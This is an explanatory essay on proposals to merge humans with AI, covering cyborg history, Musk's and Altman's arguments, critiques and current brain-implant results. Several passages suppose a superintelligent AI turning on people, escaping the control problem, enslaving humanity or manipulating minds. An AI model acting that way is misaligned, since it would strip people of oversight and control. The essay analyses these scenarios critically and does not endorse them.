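# Merging humans with machines as a response to AI, and the fiction of cyborgs and lost individuality

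## What it means to merge with a machine

Merging with machines is the idea that people should join themselves to computers, especially artificial intelligence, so closely that the two act or count as one. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). The idea has since also become a safety proposal. Elon Musk, who started the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both argued that merging with AI may be the best way for people to avoid falling behind it or coming into conflict with it.

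However, people use "merge" to mean several quite different things, and two papers from 1960 are a good place to start distinguishing them.

### The cyborg and the symbiont

The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from Manfred Clynes, a designer of scientific instruments, and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline, who were working on the problem of space travel. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. A clever enough fish with a good laboratory would instead build itself a device for breathing air. They argued that people should similarly use drugs and implanted devices to fit the body to space.

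The most nearly practical example in *Cyborgs and Space* was a small pump placed under the skin to release a drug slowly, which could already run for 200 days. Adding a sensor makes the pump part of a control loop. The sensor measures blood pressure, and the system compares the reading with a target suited to conditions in space and sets the dose according to the difference. A photograph in the paper shows a 220-gram rat carrying such a pump, captioned as one of the first cyborgs. Other parts of the plan, such as a fuel cell to take over from the lungs, were much further from being practical.

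This machinery was meant to work unconsciously, as the body's own regulation does. Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment merely to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine", whereas the cyborg would be "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Not all their proposals fit this aim. They also wanted drugs to keep astronauts awake for weeks, and because a psychotic astronaut might refuse treatment, they wanted someone on earth or a crewmate to be able to trigger the injection by remote control. The popular version went further. In July 1960 *Life* magazine printed Fred Freeman's painting of a cyborg on a distant planet, and a book that reproduced the picture explained that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres would relieve the boredom of the trip.

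People have since come to use "cyborg" more loosely. For comparing devices and stories, the most useful definition is a living being whose body or brain works together with built-in artificial parts. This includes someone with a pacemaker but not someone holding a phone.

Writers had imagined such beings long before the word existed. The *Cyborgs* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction distinguishes three common kinds. Medical cyborgs have artificial replacements for what they have lost, like the soldier in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Man that Was Used Up" (1839), who turns out to consist almost entirely of prosthetics. Functional cyborgs are modified for a job, such as space flight in Cordwainer Smith's "Scanners Live in Vain" (1950). Adaptive cyborgs have bodies redesigned for an alien environment, like the hero of Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), who is adapted for Mars. Clynes and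 Kline's astronaut is an adaptive cyborg. But E. V. Odle's novel *The Clockwork Man* had already reversed their hope in 1923 by giving its title character a mechanism in his head that is supposed to regulate his whole being. Film and television later made cyborgs a regular threat, as with the Cybermen in *Doctor Who*.

A few months before the cyborg article appeared, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a different kind of plan in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two "dissimilar organisms" living in close union. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, but they remain clearly distinct organisms.

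In 1957 Licklider tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. A computer could take over most of that work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. The two would work together in real time through a shared surface for writing and drawing, large wall displays and perhaps speech, with nothing entering the body. Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from automation, in which the remaining people mainly do whatever engineers have failed to automate.

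The cyborg of 1960 has a machine inside the body that takes no part in thought, while Licklider's partner is a machine outside the body that does. Merging as Musk describes it combines the two, putting a machine that takes part in thought inside the body.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day, and that the years of fruitful cooperation before then might number "10 or 500". People would supply the goals "at least in the early years". The case for merging begins roughly when those early years end, and people may no longer have much to contribute as separate partners.

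### Four senses of merging

In the loosest sense, merging with a machine means relying on outside tools. Musk gave the standard example to the blogger Tim Urban, in interviews that appear in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). He said that people with phones and laptops are "already a cyborg" and that leaving the phone behind feels like missing a limb. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), also dated the start of merging to the phone, but while Musk focused on the powers a phone gives its owner, Altman worried about how feeds and search engines shape what people feel and think.

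A second, narrower sense is a direct connection between brain and computer, in which signals pass between them without going through fingers, eyes or ears. Someone with paralysis who steers a robotic arm through an implant has merged with a machine in this sense. The arm and the computer are still equipment that the person operates. Companies are investing heavily in such connections. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, had raised $252 million by January 2026, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

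Musk hopes for an AI that feels like part of oneself. He divides the brain into the limbic system, which handles urges and emotions, and the cortex, which handles reasoning, and wants to add a digital "tertiary layer" to them. He and Urban discussed the example of a person stuck on a problem. The AI finds the answer, and the person thinks "I got it", just as people who want lunch say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is. No such layer exists, and Urban admitted that he could only grasp the idea for moments at a time before he went back to imagining a voice talking to him. A direct connection to the brain would not be enough to make an AI feel like part of oneself, because it could speak directly into someone's brain and still seem like a stranger. Even if it did feel that way, someone else could control it, because Musk's tertiary layer connects to an AI in the cloud and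 another party could run the servers.

Uploading, finally, means copying a brain's workings into a computer so that the mind runs there. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might be done. Researchers record the activity of a living brain. After the subject dies, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image every slice, and use software to trace the connections between cells. They then build a model from these data and run it.

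Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain, since no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell and pulse by pulse.

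In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) describe uploading as the "complete merger" of brains and computers. "Merger" seems the wrong word, because they also expect the copy to continue separately from the person and be shaped by its own experiences. "Replacement" is closer, at least where the scanning destroys the brain.

### Why "already cyborgs" proves little

Musk has a point about phones, and Urban defended it well. A phone call carries a person's thoughts whether the device is in the hand or in the throat, so if only capabilities count, the skull should not be the border.

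But Urban concluded that since people are cyborgs anyway, it probably makes sense to upgrade to a faster connection, and this does not follow. A phone can affect the mind only through the senses, and it receives only what its owner says or does. The owner can look away, disbelieve the screen, or put the phone away. Implants in the brain require surgery, and those that stimulate the brain can change its activity without first showing the owner anything. Comparing capabilities leaves out these differences in risk, consent and control, which are most of what people disagree about.

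Musk told Urban that when a connection is too slow, "your integration with AI would be very weak", and his example of a slow connection was two thumbs on a phone. One can consistently believe that merging has begun and that phones are too slow for close integration with AI, but then the merging that has begun is not the kind that is supposed to protect people.

A lifetime of phone use is no evidence that a computer could run a mind, so it doesn't support claims about uploading. Critics can make the reverse mistake by using objections to uploading against implants. Mapping a brain destroys it, which is a grave problem for anyone who hopes to survive an upload, but that is no reason to reject an electrode.

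### How a brain-computer interface reads and writes

A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. The US Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, covers both systems inside the brain and those worn on the head in its technology assessment *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024).

Reading means recording brain activity. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which an electrode close to a neuron can detect. A headset on the scalp needs no surgery but detects only the blurred activity of very many cells together. Either way, software has to learn what the signals mean for each person. The user repeatedly tries to move a hand left and then right, for example, while the software finds the pattern of activity that goes with each attempt. It can then infer the intended movement from new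 activity and move a cursor. This doesn't require a theory of the brain. Flip Sabes, an early member of Neuralink, told Wait But Why that reading signals out is an engineering problem, and that explaining where they come from is a separate one. The software only matches activity to things it has learned to recognise, which is much less than reading thoughts in the everyday sense.

Writing means changing brain activity by stimulation. A small current makes nearby neurons fire or disrupts their rhythm. Doctors already use deep brain stimulation to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and a cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on the hearing nerve. In animals, scientists can also alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. These methods are crude compared with what Musk has in mind. A device can ease a tremor by pushing one circuit in roughly the right way, but to deliver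 an idea it would have to produce the right pattern across an enormous number of cells. Urban conceded in 2017 that "we actually don't know how to talk to neurons".

The gap between reading from the brain and writing to it matters for the tertiary layer. An interface that only reads could let people give an AI orders more quickly, but they would still receive its replies through their eyes and ears. For the AI's thinking to feel like their own, the device would also have to write to the brain well.

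### Restoration and augmentation

Restoring a lost ability and augmenting a healthy person may call for similar hardware, but they differ in where the person starts. One example of restoration is a wireless headset that helps stroke patients regain control of an arm and hand. US regulators cleared it in April 2021, and it was the first wearable interface for rehabilitation to reach the market, according to GAO's earlier explainer, *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022). For an example of augmentation, *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can raise their intelligence.

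The line between restoring abilities and augmenting them is not always clear. Musk's list of early medical uses includes helping older people who forget their children's names, and he added that everyone who lives long enough declines mentally. A device that gives an eighty-year-old the memory of a forty-year-old could count as restoration or augmentation, depending on what is considered normal at eighty.

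Someone who cannot move or speak gains enormously from an interface that slowly spells out words, but a healthy person with a keyboard might gain nothing from it, or even be slowed down. Success with patients shows that the signals are usable and that people can live with the hardware, but not that an implant can lift anyone above the ordinary human level, which keeping up with AI would require.

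Governments have begun to treat augmentation as a separate issue. More than 190 countries adopted a UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025 (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026). The recommendation calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

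### What merging is supposed to solve

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. A weak system with the wrong aims is a nuisance that people can switch off, but a superintelligent one might be able to stop them. Musk asked Urban how anyone can ensure that AIs' goals are not "contrary to the best interests of humanity" if AIs are separate from people and vastly more intelligent, and his own answer was that they should not be separate.

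Advocates of merging want it to keep people both capable and safe in a world with superintelligence. Whether it would depends on what implants can do, how fast a brain can use them, and whether attaching an AI to a person makes the AI any easier to control. Another question is whether people who merged would remain individuals. Urban asked the experts he interviewed whether linked brains would become a hive mind, a group mind whose members have no will of their own. Nearly all of them expected the opposite, arguing that technology has so far made people more individual. Much science fiction assumes that a hive mind would form.

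## The arguments of Musk, Altman and others for merging

Musk and Altman have mostly argued for merging in interviews and short essays, where they give several reasons without clearly separating them. They argue that people will otherwise become irrelevant, that an AI joined to people would not turn on them, and that putting AI in everyone's hands would stop any one party from dominating. Altman adds that two species competing for dominance will fight. Any of these arguments could be wrong even if the others are right.

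All four start from the belief that nobody can prevent superhuman AI. Musk came to this view reluctantly. In 2015 he told Urban that "we shouldn't build it", but by 2017, as Urban recounts in Wait But Why, he had decided that his warnings weren't working and that he would have to help develop AI in a good way instead. Altman wrote in *The Merge* that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics rule them out. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, that hard limits on AI would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software, which anyone can copy for free. The other options he saw were to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all.

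Merging would be much less urgent if people could halt superhuman AI or delay it for a long time. Musk has presented merging as the best of a poor set of choices. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Altman asked him what a good future with AI looked like. Musk called his answer "not prescriptive" but "hopefully predictive", and said that somebody else might come up with a better approach.

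### House cats and gorillas

At the Code Conference in California in June 2016, Musk said that at any rate of progress in AI "we will be left behind by a lot". Trusted Reviews reported that, even in the benign case, he expected people to be so far below AI in intelligence that they would be like house cats, an idea he did not love. As a remedy, he proposed a "neural lace", in effect a wireless brain-computer interface, and Business Insider reported that he wanted companies to work on it.

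Musk told Urban that a house cat was "a good outcome, by the way", and a pet is at least looked after. On the television programme "Axios on HBO" in 2018, he described a worse outcome, saying that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into small habitats. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that even their jungles are so limited that they resemble big cages. Urban similarly argued that people do much of their damage to animals without hatred, when the animals are in the way of something people want.

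Written out, the argument is:

1. AI will far exceed the intelligence of people without augmentation.
2. Beings far less intelligent than those around them have no useful part to play and no say in what happens. At best they live like pets, and at worst like gorillas, on whatever land the others leave them.
3. People should not accept either fate.
4. A brain-computer interface that joined people to AI would raise their abilities enough for them to keep a useful part.
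5. Nothing else would do this as well.

Therefore, people should merge with AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Anyone with a phone already has access to a brilliant AI, so an interface has to do more than provide access. The person has to contribute something the AI would lack on its own, or there is no reason to keep consulting them. Urban saw part of this difficulty and told Musk that a person with an implant would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that the gap would remain but called more bandwidth "directionally correct".

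Ball suggests that people might contribute tacit knowledge, which they can use but could not write down. Much of what people know is tacit, and he thinks this may limit what AI can do alone. An AI with access to brain data could draw on that knowledge, and might even state a person's wishes better than the person can. In his example, someone has an essay half in mind. The AI picks up the connections between the themes, including some that the writer hasn't noticed, turns them into a prompt, and has another model research and write the essay in a few seconds.

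Ball expects much of this to come from devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that detect the brain's electrical activity, with AI interpreting the crude signal. He cites writing as a precedent for changing the mind without surgery, arguing that all but the simplest chains of deduction were out of reach before people could look at their own thoughts on a page. His conclusion is also more modest than Musk's. He thinks augmentation is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will unleash, but admits that nobody knows whether it would be enough. He argues for trying because people may well lose their primacy if they don't.

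Kurzweil is far more confident about premise 4 and gives dates. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast that during the 2030s microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles thinking, to computers in the cloud. People would then think partly with artificial neurons, and by about 2045 their intelligence would have multiplied millions of times. On this account, the human half keeps up because most of it is no longer biological. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

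### Making AI part of oneself

The house-cat argument would apply even if AI were perfectly friendly, but Musk's second argument is about unfriendly AI. He thinks that merging might solve what researchers call the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a much more intelligent AI within human control.

Musk proposes a tertiary layer, an AI that would feel like part of oneself. Urban uses the term for both the electrodes in the brain and the activity that flows through them. Even if the AI objected to someone's plan at work, the disagreement would feel like an internal debate, similar to the one people now have about whether to work or procrastinate.

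Musk argues that a brain with an added digital layer could be stable because people already live with two very different systems in one head, the cortex and the limbic system. He told Altman in 2016 that the two occasionally disagree but generally work well together, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. At the Code Conference, he had suggested that a digital layer could work with the rest of the brain in the same way, ScienceAlert reported.

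Musk thinks AI remains outside the self because communication is slow, especially when people speak or type. Language also loses information, because a speaker has to compress a thought into words and a listener has to guess at the original. He expects that two people with brain interfaces could pass a concept between them without compressing it, and that a person and an AI could do the same. He told Urban that without a faster connection the AI will go off by itself, because people are "too slow to talk to", and that the more separate it is, "the more likely it is to turn on us".

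The steps are these:

1. An AI that is separate from people and vastly more intelligent may have aims that conflict with theirs, and people have no sure way to prevent this.
2. The more closely an AI and a person are integrated, the less likely the AI is to turn on people.
3. Slow communication is the main obstacle to close integration.
4. A brain-computer interface can make communication fast enough for the AI to become part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system are.

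Therefore, merging would keep AI from turning on people.

This argument depends on premise 2. The last two premises concern engineering, and a good enough device could make both true without changing the AI's aims. Musk supports premise 2 mainly with the analogy to the cortex and the limbic system, so the analogy has to hold for an AI that did not evolve with the rest of the brain and runs largely on computers elsewhere.

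In 2016 Musk told Altman that if everyone who wanted to could merge, "we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI, collectively". He was more cautious at a summit in Dubai in February 2017, where, according to Fortune, he said a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The usefulness problem is the one he illustrated with house cats, so he was treating the two problems as distinct.

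Musk also told Urban that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of merging. He chose brain interfaces over genetics because a child takes twenty years to become an adult, and "we just don't have that amount of time". In 2017 he estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use an interface in about eight to ten years, or around 2025 to 2027.

### AI extensions for billions of people

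Musk also worries about who will control AI. In the 2016 interview he was more concerned, at least at first, that someone would misuse an AI than that it would develop a will of its own. Even a well-meaning developer could lose it to a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency. He used Superman as a comparison, saying there would be no problem if everyone came from the planet Krypton, but there would be if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality.

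Urban presents OpenAI and Neuralink as two parts of one plan to make AI, in Abraham Lincoln's phrase, "of the people, by the people, for the people". Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to develop AI in the open, so that many groups could build on its research and no single pioneer would get far ahead. That was meant to make AI "by" and "for" the people. Neuralink would make it "of" the people by turning it into an extension of each person. Musk wanted a world with "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would decide the future together. In 2018 he told Axios that he wanted to prevent intelligence from being "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations".

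1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great power over those who lack it.
2. If one person, company, government or machine holds that power alone, nobody else can stop its misuse.
3. If billions of people hold comparable shares of it, the rest can restrain anyone who tries to dominate.
4. Merging would give an AI extension to everyone who wants one, and each extension would act on its owner's will.

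Therefore, merging would keep any single person or machine from dominating.

Premise 3, the critical one, requires the shares to be roughly equal and defence to be about as easy as attack. Urban admitted that people with such powers would be scary and that open research helps bad actors too, but he trusted that there would be "lots of checks and balances". Ball similarly cited Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who observed that equality lets everyone form vast hopes while leaving each person individually weak. If everybody commands the equivalent of a thousand expert employees, having them becomes less remarkable. An example that Musk himself gave Axios counts against the premise. He said that anyone could already build a swarm of assassin drones cheaply, using face-recognition chips from phones, small explosive charges and standard drones.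 With weapons like that, wide distribution would arm attackers at least as readily as it restrained them.

Premise 3, if true, is a reason to share AI widely, which doesn't require anyone to merge. For example, a plan that OpenAI published in 2026 includes giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do), which would spread power without implants. An argument from premise 3 to merging also needs the worry behind the control argument, that separate AIs might not stay loyal to their owners. Urban added this worry. He called monopoly a problem that OpenAI hoped to solve, but thought an AI that belonged only to itself might be a much bigger problem.

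### Two species, one team

Altman's argument in *The Merge* is about rivalry. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". He argued that it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". This argument doesn't mention bandwidth, so it could hold even if Musk is wrong about the importance of speed.

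Altman saw two possible futures. In one, people serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the operating system and then has nothing left to do. In the other future, people work out how to merge successfully. Altman had put the danger more starkly to *The New Yorker* in 2016, saying that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, quotes the remark in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*.

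1. People and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species.
2. Only one species can be dominant.
3. Two species that want something only one of them can have will come into conflict.
4. That conflict would end with one side enslaving the other.
5. A merge would make people and AI a single team whose members cared about one another.

Therefore, a merge is probably the best outcome available.

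Premise 1 is a large assumption, and Altman gave no reason in *The Merge* for expecting AI to want dominance. Even if it is true, the conclusion depends most on premise 5. Humans are one species and have often fought one another, so belonging to one species would not by itself make humans and AI a team. The forms of merging that Altman lists also differ greatly. He wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". A person and a chatbot who became friends would still be separate, so any peace between them would depend on how each regarded the other.

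### What Musk and Altman have said since

Musk has repeatedly raised the problem of bandwidth, the rate at which people can communicate. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, according to *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the fan site Musk Wiki. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", Fortune (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him as adding that this symbiosis could lead to an AI "that is better for humanity".

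He gave a new version of the argument to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026. According to 快科技's report on the interview, *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that a person's bandwidth peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers communicate at trillions. (This is consistent with the much lower figure from 2024, which was an average that included sleep and silence.) He said that an AI that fast would find talking with people like people talking to trees, and that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between humans and machines. In 2017 he had warned that a slow connection makes AI more likely to turn on people, whereas he now argued that communication would be too slow even if the AI were friendly and wanted to serve. The newer claim is easier to accept, since an AI would plausibly serve people better if they could tell it more. But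 it assumes the AI's goodwill, which the control argument was supposed to secure.

Musk also acknowledged that current devices have far less bandwidth than he has in mind. In late October he predicted that Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, could eventually carry information faster than speech or typing, according to NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact*.

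In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten, according to CEO Interviews' *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He still foresaw an "age of amazing abundance". By the standard he set in 2017, brain interfaces would have to catch up within those years. In November he predicted that "super intelligence will hack your limbic system", as Shaikh reported in *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain*. This prediction fits badly with his idea of a tertiary layer, in which AI and the limbic system are supposed to be partners.

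Altman has moved further from his original argument, at least in public. He wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted by Torres), and he co-founded Merge Labs. In 2026, however, his main themes have been individual power and the danger of concentrating it. In April, his *Our principles* (2026) described a future in which people gain capability and agency, and warned that this was not guaranteed. On 1 May he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* contrasted the post with a year of layoffs that many executives had openly blamed on AI. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a later note that Altman wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that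 control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that in August he told the podcaster David Senra he feared control of AI by a handful of companies or people, and said that people should "deeply control the future".

These statements belong with the argument about spreading power, and they describe people using tools, whereas in 2017 Altman was talking about a rival species. The two positions are compatible if close reliance on a chatbot counts as merging, as it did in *The Merge*. But using a tool is not the same as being on a team with it, and if AI remains a tool, there is no rival species to fight.

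### The charge that merging would itself end humanity

Torres doesn't believe that Altman's aims have changed, and argues that his best and worst cases both end in human extinction. AI cannot become biological, so people could form one species with it only by becoming digital. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories at will. Torres regards them as a new species of "digital posthumans". If everyone became one, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, so in Torres's view Altman is claiming that "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct".

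Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve life for human beings as they are, but objects to technology that would replace human beings with something else. Torres also objects on grounds of fairness, expecting the billionaires who own the computers to keep most people out, and warns that a tyrant who gained control of digital minds could torture them for ever.

The charge is strongest against uploading, and Altman has given Torres good reason to raise it. Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said "I'd love that". He later signed up with Nectome, a startup that hopes to make it possible for him after his death. But *The Merge* mentions only electrodes and chatbots, and a person with electrodes in the brain still has a human body and can have human children. Torres also claims that, according to Altman, AI and the people who had merged with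 it would enslave everyone else, but the quotation doesn't support this, because Altman was describing what would happen if there were no merge.

The advocates' writings suggest how they would answer. In Altman's view, humanity fades out if people fail to merge. He calls those who come after a merge humanity's "descendants", which implies that something of humanity goes on in them. Musk's tertiary layer would leave the rest of the brain in place. He testified in 2026 that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of that exchange. Ball replies that the merge may be quite mundane and "does not necessarily mean that we will all become cyborgs". He says people would decide for themselves how far to go, and he hopes their choices would differ widely.

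Part of this disagreement is about what "humanity" means. If it means a biological species, uploading everyone would end it, even if the uploaded minds were happy. If it means the people now alive and whatever they care about, the answer depends on whether a person survives being uploaded.

Ball himself points out a weakness in the appeal to choice. He wants people to be able to refuse for medical, family or religious reasons, but he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He doubts that markets would protect the people who refuse, so governments would have to, though he is otherwise deeply sceptical of regulating the merge. He writes that protecting them is what worries him most, because he is not sure it is possible.

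## What brain implants can do now

The implants closest to what Musk has in mind record brain activity and let people with paralysis control a computer or talk through a synthetic voice. Other devices stimulate the nervous system, mainly to restore hearing, touch or sight. No device available today both records and stimulates well enough to resemble a tertiary layer.

### From surgery to a moving cursor

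Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016. Before the implant, he spent eight years using a tablet by tapping it with a stick held in his mouth. A caregiver had to put the stick in place, and he could use it only while sitting up, which gave him pressure sores. In Ashlee Vance's cover story for *Life*, also titled *The Merge*, he says he hesitated at first, and that his only worry about the operation was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong.

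On 28 January 2024, a surgeon at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull. A robot then sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes and lead to a device about the size of a coin, which sits in the skull and communicates wirelessly. Arbaugh went home the next day.

Arbaugh's injury cut the route from his brain to his muscles, but the neurons in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to move his hand. The electrodes detect this firing, and a decoder, a program trained on his attempts at movement, moves the cursor to match. He watches the cursor and adjusts, much as someone using a mouse does.

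The usual test of cursor control is a grid in which one square at a time lights up for the user to click. The score, in bits per second, combines speed and accuracy. Each correct click is worth more on a grid with more squares, and wrong clicks lower the score. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 8 bits per second means roughly 49 correct clicks a minute. The score measures how fast the user conveys information through the device, which is far slower than the electrodes collect data.

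According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, a record for a brain-computer interface, and later reached 8.0. Neuralink's own engineers score about 10 with a mouse, so the implant had brought him close to ordinary computer use. In one week he used the implant for 69 hours, about half for his own purposes, such as chess and *Civilization VI*. He has since gone back to university to study neuroscience, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

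Within weeks of the operation, many of the threads had pulled out of Arbaugh's brain. He put the share at 85 per cent, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His score fell to about 2 bits per second. He asked whether the implant could be fixed or replaced, but Neuralink's medical team preferred to avoid a second brain operation, so the engineers changed the software instead. They made it more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved how it turned signals into movement, and redesigned the user interface. His score then climbed back to around 8 bits per second.

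The recovery shows that a good decoder can do a lot with little data, but most of the hardware in the first patient's brain stopped working almost immediately.

For the second participant, Alex, surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported that no threads had retracted. Alex was moving a cursor within five minutes of connecting the device, and on the second day he designed a mount for its charger. But Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that only about 400 of his 1,024 electrodes were providing signals.

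Leigh Hochberg, a neurologist who has run several trials of brain-computer interfaces, told Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that using the best ones should feel as natural as moving one's own body. He takes it as a good sign when participants can't explain how they just did something. This partly supports Musk, since it suggests people can stop noticing an interface. But Vance goes too far in saying Arbaugh has AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant only reads brain signals, so he gets a chatbot's answers the same way anyone else does.

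### Neuralink's trials in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and has now implanted its device in more than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Seven of them are in the British study, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. On 25 November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the country. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for selling a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and that a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

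The LINK trial is for American adults severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable caregiver, and should expect to take part for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The trial will test whether they can control digital devices well enough to be more independent in daily life. Neuralink has not announced how many people it will enrol.

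After the trial, Neuralink would have to apply for approval to sell the implant, and the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months. If the company waits for two years of data before applying, it is unlikely to sell the implant in the United States before 2030, even to patients.

### Turning attempted speech into words

People can write faster when the decoder interprets their attempts to type or speak than when they move a cursor to pick out letters. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who typed by attempting the finger movements. The better of them reached 22 words per minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, an error rate similar to an able-bodied typist's. Tesla North reports that Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements.

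The best published results for speech come from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose own speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. When Harrell tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is trying to make. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a computer can read them aloud in an imitation of his voice from before his illness.

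Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 per minute. His earlier options had been an expert interpreter, at 6.8 words per minute, or a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3. He has kept a full-time job. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) quotes Harrell as calling it "very sweet" to look into his wife's eyes when she hears that voice.

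Card and colleagues report a word accuracy of more than 99 per cent, but not under the same conditions as the 56 words per minute. Harrell exceeded 99 per cent when he tried to read set sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed them silently, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In everyday use, the system got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 per cent, rated 26 per cent mostly correct, and marked the remaining 8 per cent or so as wrong.

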